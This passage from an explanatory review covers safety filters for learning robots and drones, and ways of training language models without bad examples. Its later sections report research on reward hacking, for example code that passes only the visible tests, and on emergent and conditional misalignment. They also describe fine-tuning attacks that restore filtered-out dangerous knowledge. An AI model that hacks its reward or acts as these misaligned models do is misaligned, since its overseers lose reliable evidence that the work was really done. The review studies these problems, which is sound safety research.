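Gadipudi and colleagues also compared copying with CBF-RL, the combination of filter and penalty that had worked well for single robots. They rebuilt CBF-RL on a multi-robot version of soft actor-critic instead of its original learning algorithm. The table shows results, again without a filter, for robots that had momentum and sensed only their surroundings.

| Scene | Collisions, copying | Collisions, CBF-RL | Goals reached, copying | Goals reached, CBF-RL |
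|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | 0% | 2.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | 0% | 22.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 0% | 44.0% | 93.4% | 11.4% |

The methods performed similarly with one robot, but CBF-RL did far worse than the others with several. The researchers attribute this to its penalty, which discourages approaching anything too fast, because every route through a crowded crossing approaches something. Even with the filter on, CBF-RL got no more than 13% of robots to their goals, so removing the filter did not cause the low success rate in the last row.

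The comparison is a weak test of penalties in general. Gadipudi and colleagues tried only three penalty weights, with one training run each, and the largest worked best. A heavier penalty might have prevented more collisions, though perhaps by making the robots more cautious, and they already seldom reached their goals. The algorithm matters too, since soft actor-critic was also the worst choice without any penalty. The results show that this version of CBF-RL doesn't extend well to teams, but a better-tuned version might.

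### Flying without the filter

The researchers then flew the copied policies on small quadrotor drones, three or five at a time, without a filter or any further training. A motion-capture system measured the drones' positions, and a laptop ran the policy. The drones flew at a fixed height and moved more slowly than the simulated ones. In most flights, the obstacles were stacks of buckets, which the policy treated as nearly twice their real width.

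In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. Two of these flights used five drones, although the policy had trained with only three. In the remaining flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. They had followed their commands accurately, so the policy caused the contact by steering them towards each other. With so few flights, the true contact rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one flight in 700 to more than one in four.

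## Keeping the shield in place for good

Gadipudi and colleagues ran no filter in the one flight where two drones touched, because they wanted to test the policy alone. A company that flies drones commercially has no such reason to switch its filter off. If the filter always stays on, what the policy would do without it may not matter. For instance, Könighofer and colleagues trained four snakes in different ways, and with the shield on, each won between 906 and 925 of its 1,000 games.

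Relying on a shield can even be useful. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. A shield that caught mistakes let them wait longer, and they needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many commands per episode without it.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives the mathematical case for leaving the filter on. Its theorem applies to tasks in which a violation must never happen, however rarely. As with the water tank, let W be the set of all states from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, and let allowed(s) be the actions that are certain to keep it in W. F(s, a) is again the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a. The filter is perfect if, in every state s in W,

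F(s, a) is in allowed(s), for every proposal a

F(s, a) = a, for every a in allowed(s)

The first condition means that the filter prevents every violation. The second makes it "least restrictive", because it never changes a safe proposal.

Such a filter prevents all violations during training, whatever algorithm the agent uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges with the filter on, if it still explores enough. If the trained policy comes within ε of the best possible reward with the filter on, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best reward that any perfectly safe policy could earn.

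The argument for this last part is short. The value V(s) of a state is the highest total reward the agent can expect from there. It equals the immediate reward r plus the value of the next state, discounted by γ, for the best available choice:

with the filter: V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, F(s, a)) + γ × average V(next state) ]

using only safe actions: V(s) = max over a in allowed(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ × average V(next state) ]

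In the first equation, the agent can propose anything, but the executed action is always in allowed(s). The agent can execute any action in allowed(s) by proposing it, since the filter doesn't change safe proposals. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of executed actions, so they have the same solution.

This also makes a filtered policy unreliable by itself. The theorem concerns only executed actions, so a policy can be optimal under it even if many of the policy's proposals are unsafe. The theorem also puts no limit on how long training takes, so action aliasing can still slow learning.

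### What "perfect" demands

The water tank's shield is least restrictive if every flow in its model can really occur. A barrier filter usually restricts more than it needs to. For example, suppose a disc that can change its velocity instantly is half a metre from a wall, with a hundredth of a second between steps. A least restrictive filter would allow any approach speed below 50 metres per second, because the disc could still stop dead at the next step. The barrier filter described earlier allows only one metre per second. Because it is stricter than necessary, the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of reward.

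Finding W is also hard. The standard exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, and the simulated car in the paper's experiments had at least 40 sensor readings. The researchers therefore trained a network to estimate which states were safe, and built two filters from it:

- The first filter relied on the network's estimate. It let some violations through, though fewer than occurred with two standard training methods that had no filter.
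- The second simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come safely to a near stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks.

With both filters, the final reward was at least as high as with the unfiltered methods. This supports the theorem, though the filter with no violations could use a simulator at every step.

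A task that permits some risk may have no perfect filter. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small example, restated here in terms of driving. A car arrives at one of two junctions, each with a 50% chance. Both junctions have a safe road and a road that always ends in a crash, and the chance of a crash must not exceed 50%.

A policy that takes the bad road at only one of the two junctions obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it at both always crashes. A shield observes only what the policy does at the junction the car has reached, and this doesn't reveal what the policy would have done at the other. A shield that permits the bad road at both junctions therefore allows the policy that always crashes, while one that blocks it at either junction interferes with a policy that obeys the rule.

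### Training and competing with the same filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a permanent filter in a game between two four-legged robots. The robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies with that filter on, against current and earlier versions of their opponents. The reward did not penalize overrides. In matches, each robot kept the filter it had trained with.

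They compared this method with four others that trained without a filter and discouraged violations in different ways. Each of those policies also played with the same filter added after training. The table gives the results of a simulated tournament in which every method played all the others.

| Training | Games won, no filter | Games won, with filter | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, with filter |
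|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Penalty adjusted to meet a violation limit | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| Violation limit applied at each update | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Filter on throughout training | not tested | 76.5% | not tested | 90.0% |

Adding the filter after training made every policy safer but hardly changed its win rate. Wu and colleagues explain that robots trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe moves, so it kept interrupting their play. A robot trained with the filter could lose a game because an override slowed it at the wrong moment, which gave it an incentive to avoid needless overrides. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't report how often the filter intervened, only wins and violations.

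*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a related problem in robots that learn from demonstrations. A filter's corrections can take such a robot into states its demonstrations never covered, where it may fail at its task. A policy can therefore be unprepared when a shield is added, as well as when one is removed.

The robots trained with the filter were also harder to exploit. Wu and colleagues measured this as the share of games each method's strongest opponent won minus the share it lost. The figure was 0.11 against their method and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the others. They also prove that, with perfect filters, once a pair of policies reaches equilibrium in the filtered game, neither side can do better by switching to another safe policy. The proof doesn't cover opponents that break the rules, although the tournament included some policies that often did.

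The team then had a real robot play against a person, ten times as attacker and ten as defender. With the filter, it achieved its aim seven times in each role, and avoided violations in eight attacks and nine defences. The best unfiltered method achieved its aim in five attacks and six defences. Ten trials in each role are too few to establish differences of this size.

These results are good evidence for training robots with the same filter that will stay on after training. They don't show whether the robots learned to avoid violations themselves, because Wu and colleagues never ran the filter-trained policies without the filter. Even with the filter on, a tenth of their simulated games included a violation.

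### Trial and error offers no guarantee either

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* shows why an agent that has learned from its own mistakes can disappoint, though critics of permanent shielding might prefer one. Its two tasks take place in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Where slippery ground lay beside lava, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. It had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on each slippery tile.

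During training, two groups of agents had shields that blocked any move with a risk above 1% or 0.1%. They soon earned high rewards and fell into the lava only a few times, because the shields kept them away from it. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward, but they were still falling in when training ended.

Such an agent may be learning the behaviour that earns the most reward. Suppose it gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava. A route beside the lava carries a 4% risk of a fall, and a safer route takes ten steps longer. The risky route is worth about 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the safer route's value to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90 points. To maximise its reward, the agent should therefore take the risky route, however many times it has fallen in.

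A heavier penalty would correct this example, but not every failure comes from the reward. In the second task, the agent had to avoid an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. The adversary kept catching the unshielded agent throughout training, although the agent lost a point each time and earned little. With a shield that allowed no risk, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary.

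Each curve averages five training runs. The experiments show that agents can make mistakes without learning to avoid them. But the researchers did not test the shielded agents with the shield off, so the results don't show that shielded agents learn to avoid mistakes any better.

### Outside the conditions in the model

A filter's guarantee holds only while its assumptions about the world are true. Engineers call the conditions covered by the guarantee the filter's operational design domain. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) took a filter outside this domain by making a simulated racetrack slippery without changing the filter's model.

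Their racing policy had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand bends, and the test tracks had sharp corners in both directions. The filter calculated h, the car's clearance from the edge of the track during the best of three emergency stops. It then required

h(next step) ≥ (1 − c) × h(now)

where c is the largest share of the clearance that the car may use up in one step. A strict filter set c at 8% and a permissive one at 55%. A third version varied c with a measure of how familiar the policy's sensor readings were, so that it was stricter in unfamiliar places. Each version drove 60 laps in each condition.

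| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, reduced grip | Lap time, reduced grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varied with familiarity | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

With normal grip, the permissive filter was as safe as the strict one and a second faster. When grip fell, cars using it crashed in one lap out of six. The theorem's ideal filter has this drawback because it steps in only when necessary, which leaves no margin for errors in its model.

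Varying the strictness seems to combine the advantages of both filters, but it worked here partly by coincidence. The familiarity measure can't detect a slippery surface. It made the filter stricter at sharp corners because their shape was new to the policy, and reduced grip happened to be dangerous at those same corners. On a wet bend with a familiar shape, the filter would have stayed permissive.

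#### Accurate positions and enough time

Even a filter with a correct model needs accurate information about where objects are. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) used a simulator as a nearly ideal filter for robot arms. At each decision, the filter simulated the policy's proposed movement in an exact copy of the scene. If the simulation showed a violation, such as knocking over or pushing another object, the filter tested 15 alternatives and two simple retreats and chose the safest. On one set of tasks, this raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%.

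Bolla then gave the filter slightly wrong object positions. A typical error of about three millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. With an error of just over two millimetres, the filter still recognised most dangerous proposals, but it was much worse at picking a safe replacement. A real robot would have to estimate these positions from its cameras.

The filter was also too slow for a robot that makes a new decision every quarter of a second. Checking a safe proposal took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and replacing an unsafe one took 5 to 8 seconds, so the delay was longest when the filter was most needed. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but looking further ahead would quickly lengthen it again. In Snake, the time to compute the shield grew exponentially with the number of steps it looked ahead, staying under a second for 17 steps but averaging more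 than ten seconds for close to 30.

Designers must therefore plan for moments when the filter cannot produce a good answer. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists requirements for a filter, including recent position estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when the filter's calculation fails.

### What a shield failure costs

The harm from a failed shield depends on the policy behind it. Suppose a filter stops working in one run in 1,000. When Yang and colleagues tested policies without the filter, the one trained with only a filter failed in 61% of layouts, and the one trained with a filter and a penalty failed in 7%. At those rates, outages would cause about six failed runs in 10,000 for the first policy and fewer than one for the second.

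A policy that depends on its shield also gives a working shield more chances to make a mistake. If a shield wrongly permits one in 10,000 unsafe proposals, a policy that makes 1,000 unsafe proposals an hour will get one through every ten hours on average. With the same shield, a policy that makes ten an hour will get one through every 1,000 hours, so it will take a hundredth as many unsafe actions.

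Designers can't assume they know whether a policy depends on its shield. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) tested agents that docked a simulated spacecraft, training ten agents with each method. In a two-dimensional version of the task, agents trained with a shield succeeded in 92% of attempts with it on and 34% with it off. Adding a penalty for interventions changed these figures to 73% and 46%, which reduced the dependence but didn't remove it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the shield on (89%) and off (92%). Some agents became dependent and others did not, even when only the random numbers used in training differed.

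### Combining a shield with a safer policy

Designers can train a policy to avoid violations and still leave the shield on. *BarrierFormer* (2026) keeps the filter running after training in its version of CBF-RL. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also recommend keeping the filter. In their drone experiment, a penalty large enough to remove most of the policy's dependence on the filter lowered its score with the filter on by less than 2%.

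Training the policy to be safe on its own and also keeping the filter seems a better default than relying on either safeguard alone. The theorem shows that a policy behind a perfect filter can perform well without such training. But the filters in these experiments were imperfect, and a policy that does less damage when its filter fails is worth a small loss of reward.

The two safeguards may still fail together. On the slippery racetrack, the loss of grip invalidated the filter's guarantee and also raised the unfiltered policy's crashes from 45 of 60 laps to all 60. This problem could be worse for a policy that learned from the filter's penalties. If the filter's model assumes dry ground, the policy will learn to brake in time for dry ground, and both will brake too late on wet ground.

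Training against a stricter filter than the one that stays on after training could give the policy some safety margin of its own. But the policy would also keep to the stricter limits when conditions are good. The strict filter added about a second to a 30-second lap for Borquez and Fisac's cars.

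## Language models trained without bad examples

A racing car's filter can calculate how close the car is to the edge of the track. Developers of language models have no such formula for harmful text, so they have mostly tried to prevent bad behaviour by choosing what the models learn from. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers and refusals of harmful requests.

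Most experiments on the subject leave harmful text out of one of these stages. They don't use a shield to block the model's actions, so the results are evidence about learning without bad examples but only indirect evidence about dependence on a shield.

### When a language-model agent loses its support

Language models can also act as agents that use software tools, and a shield can block their actions much as it blocks a robot's. In an example from *MENTOR* (2026), an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance. The shield blocks the booking, shows the agent the rule it broke and suggests a different action. This protects an agent in use, but the example doesn't show what an agent would learn from being blocked throughout training.

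To test whether preventing mistakes during training makes an agent avoid harm robustly, researchers would have to block its harmful actions during reinforcement learning and later remove the block. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, although one may have appeared elsewhere. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a chess-playing language model with a list of permitted moves in its prompt. But the model can still choose a move that isn't on the list, which ends the attempt and brings a fixed penalty, so it learns from being penalized for its errors.

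Software that writes code with a language model often uses a true mask, which removes tokens that would make the code invalid, such as the name of a variable that doesn't exist. Kim (2026) proposes keeping this mask on during training too, in *Constraint-Aware Training*. As in Huang and Ontañón's example, training then does not directly adjust the logit of a masked token.

If the possible names are x, y and z, the mask forbids z, and the training text continues with x four times out of five and y once, masked training gives the same error to a model with probabilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and one with (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Without the mask, the second model would pick the forbidden name half the time. Kim accepts this because the mask stays on, and a model that relies on the mask to enforce the rule can be smaller. In a synthetic test with 12 of 61 names allowed, masked training became almost perfectly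 accurate once the model could summarise its context in 11 numbers. Kim proves that a model trained without the mask needs at least 24 numbers, and even with 64 its remaining error was about a hundred times larger.

Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, did run a removal test, though they removed help rather than a safety block. Their agents answered questions about large collections of code. The full support, or harness, kept notes on progress, set the order of work and checked draft answers. The agents were trained to copy a stronger model's successful runs. The table gives average scores out of 100 on one set of questions for a model with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network.

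| Training | Score with full support | Score with tools only |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 66.8 | 59.9 |
| Copying whole runs made with full support | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| Copying, with the harness's decisions written out as part of the answer | 75.7 | 72.0 |
| The same, followed by runs made with less and less support | 76.5 | 77.0 |

Part of the collapse in the second row came from the way the researchers presented the runs, rather than from dependence on the harness. A model trained to copy whole runs made with tools only also did badly when tested with tools only, scoring 32.5. The model in the third row avoids most of the loss because it practises decisions the harness used to make, such as whether it has enough evidence to stop.

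Withdrawing support gradually raised the score with tools only by another five points. In a larger, 35-billion-parameter model, it added 0.4 points on the same questions, because that model had hardly depended on its harness. The later models also received more training, and the researchers trained each model only once, so the gradual withdrawal may not explain the gain. The scores measure the quality of answers about code, not how often an agent does harm.

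### Removing harmful text or labelling it

Developers who don't want a model to write abuse can remove abusive text from its training data, or keep the text and label it so that the model learns what abuse looks like and which label goes with it. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tried labelling in models of around 100 million parameters, using scores for how well each text matched human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models wrote less toxic text than models corrected only by fine-tuning.

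#### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to suppress

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers leave toxic text in the training data without labelling it. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from cleaned web pages, plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

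They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method was to tell it to be respectful. Another, preference training, fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. A third, steering, finds directions in the network's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from toxicity while the model writes. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of a set of test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

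| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had read toxic text was more toxic at first and less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, for example, shifting the network's activity one unit away from toxicity also shifts it 0.8 away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.2, steering away from toxicity affects informal speech much less. In a tiny test network, a pattern's overlap with others fell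 as the researchers added more examples of it.

In the billion-parameter models, a simple classifier reading the network's internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, if the model had trained on 4chan. But steering uses only the parts of the network where the classifier is most accurate, and the models trained on 4chan had more parts where its accuracy was high.

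Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because it left the two models almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering did more damage to the model trained with toxic data, which may partly explain its very low toxicity. When toxic data made up more than 10% of the training data, steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model.

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of labelling every text with its toxicity, which lowered the score on the same test to between 19 and 22. Labelling helped much less on a second set of prompts, where the scores were 28 to 30, compared with 31 for clean text alone.

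#### Harmful text rewritten as a lesson

Maini and colleagues tested removal and labelling in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored the training text from 0, for harmless, to 5. They then tried several ways of using the harmful part:

- Another language model rewrote moderately harmful text so that it explained the harm. One example turns the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
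- The worst text became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant refuses and explains why.
- Those dialogues then became articles about the ethics of the request.
- In the original harmful text, the researchers inserted a special warning label at random points, making up about 5% of the length.

The researchers then gave all the models the same fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the models refused nearly every harmful request regardless of their pretraining. Next, the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but can still weaken earlier safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

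| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics added | 20.0% |
| With warning labels added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too little harmful text to learn how to respond to it. The rest of the table fits that explanation, but keeping only text scored 0 also removes facts and variety unrelated to harm, and that loss could explain the five-point gap. The much larger improvement from 43.8% to 20.0% is better evidence that models benefit from examples of how to handle harmful material.

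The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers used them only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. The labels also allow a form of protection at run time. As the model writes, software can estimate how likely the warning label is to follow each possible continuation and discard the riskiest half. Because this search is an added safeguard, results with it switched on don't show how the model behaves alone.

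Later training does not always erase safety training so easily. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained tool-using agents first for safety and then for helpfulness alone, and they kept 84% of their safety gains. The agents worked in simulated environments where another language model scored them, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Maini and colleagues' results.

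*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) repeats the warning that simple filtering can leave a model unable to handle unsafe inputs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the usual training mixture to make models better behaved. This method doesn't obviously require developers to filter the rest of the mixture, and it appeared to affect general abilities only marginally.

### Why missing facts are harder to restore

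Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text after removing material related to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the collection. A milder filter used a classifier to restore harmless documents during the last part of pretraining.

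The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material, which the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but their general abilities did not noticeably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text removed from their training data. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

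Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which leaves the knowledge in the model but scrambles the internal activity that dangerous topics produce. That protection quickly failed under the same fine-tuning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because some concern knowledge and others concern propensities, which are tendencies such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. A specific scientific fact may appear in only a few documents. A model that has never read them usually can't work out the fact from its other knowledge, so an attacker has to find the fact and teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset they used for their attacks was part of a project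 that cost more than $200,000.

Bad conduct does not require rare information, so filtering removes little that an attacker would need to restore. A model trained without insults has still learned the words they are made of, and a model that can answer harmless questions helpfully only has to do the same with harmful ones. Refusing a harmful request, however, requires the model to recognise it, and examples of harm help with that. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones.

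This explanation is still a hypothesis. The experiments used different models and tests, and nobody has yet varied knowledge and conduct within one of these designs.

Even when filtering succeeds, the model hasn't learned to avoid anything. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it to answer well. An agent that can search the web might find such passages on its own. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passages, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

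### Training a model to recover from a bad start

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If an answer to a harmful request begins with "Certainly, first you need", the most likely continuation is more of the same. A model that has only learned to begin with a refusal may have no practice at stopping in the middle. The situation resembles that of a robot whose filter has kept it from ever speeding towards a wall. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly

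chance of a bad start × chance of continuing after it

Training on refusals mainly lowers the chance that a model starts a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Maini and colleagues note that this leaves models vulnerable to hostile prompts and later fine-tuning. If an attacker can force a bad start, that chance becomes 1, and the model can prevent harm only by not continuing the harmful answer.

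Recovery training lowers the second factor. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained language models to backtrack by producing a special marker when an answer goes wrong and then starting again. The training examples include unsafe beginnings, which the models learn to abandon.

More recent work applies the idea to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Self-ReSET* (2026) argues that refusal training fails to generalise because these models train only on harmless reasoning but inevitably drift into unsafe reasoning when used. Earlier researchers dealt with this by preparing examples of flawed reasoning. Some inserted a word such as "wait" where the model should turn back, and others wrote out a reflection and a correction.

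*Self-ReSET* reviews studies in which copying such examples taught recovery less effectively than reinforcement learning did. The prepared mistakes differ from those the model itself makes. Cao and Borrelli had the same problem with their racing network, which drove more safely after training on the states its own driving led to. A developer who wants a model to recover from bad reasoning must therefore either let it reason badly in training or predict how it will reason badly.

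Models may not need much new ability to recover from unsafe reasoning. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) tested a monitor that scores a model's reasoning as it appears and inserts the words "Wait, think safely" when the score is too low. On one benchmark of hostile prompts, this reduced the success rate of attacks on one model from 63% to 6%. Intervening in the first one to three steps of reasoning was usually enough, and accuracy on a mathematics test hardly changed.

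The models could evidently recover when something prompted them to. But the monitor works while the model is in use and doesn't change the model itself, so the model may still fail to recover without a prompt.

### Preventing reward hacks or reframing them

Reward hacking means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests it can see but fails on every other input. Developers can try to prevent the hacks, or they can let them happen and change what the model learns from them.

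Anthropic studied this choice in 2025, in training that resembled its production runs. The results below come from other experiments.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares the two approaches in a small test environment built to make hacking easy to detect. One form of prevention was a fixed penalty each time the software detected a hack. Penalties brought the hacking rate below 20%, and larger ones reduced it more. They also had some effect on other tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty reduced hacking from 38% to 15% on one set of programming problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

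The other form was to leave out bad examples. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns by copying demonstrations, some of which contained hacks. When the researchers removed those demonstrations, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model still learned the real task well. This seems to conflict with the results on toxic text. Filtering probably worked here because the model had learned the hack from the demonstrations and rarely discovered it on its own. It would help less with a loophole that the model could easily find by trial and error.

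Penalties have a different weakness, since they apply only to hacks the software detects. A model could still earn full reward from undetected hacks, much as the Road Runner agent did when it found the corner its Blocker couldn't classify.

#### Asking for the hack

The alternative is inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning models on flawed examples. If the training data contains programs that work only on the visible tests, for example, the researchers change the instructions to ask for such programs. When the model is later given ordinary instructions, it is less likely to cheat than if it had been trained with the original ones.

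The reasoning is that training changes a model only as far as its predictions are wrong. To predict cheating code after a prompt for honest code, the model has to become more inclined to cheat in general. After a prompt for cheating, it would have predicted that code anyway, so little has to change. Wichers and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the prompts that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training also gave the best protection when used in training.

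In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation prompting suppressed hacking faster than penalties did and nearly eliminated it once the researchers removed the instruction. But performance on the real task dropped early in training and only partly recovered, whereas penalties and filtered demonstrations preserved that performance. Prevention did better in this test, where the researchers could detect the hacks or filter them out. Inoculation is more useful when developers know some examples are bad but can't tell which.

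#### Bad behaviour that spreads

The choice matters more because training on one kind of bad behaviour can lead to others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured this in models fine-tuned to give risky advice. They misbehaved in 49% of tests similar to their training and in 41% of tests on other subjects. A version of inoculation carried out before the fine-tuning lowered these rates to 21% and 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced misbehaviour further on the similar tests and by about the same amount on the others.

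*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that some of the remaining problem can be hard to detect. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as inoculation. The resulting models still misbehaved under several other instructions, some of them harmless. The same instructions produced no misbehaviour in the original model or in one fine-tuned on secure code. A developer who tested the inoculated models only with their usual instructions could have missed the misbehaviour.
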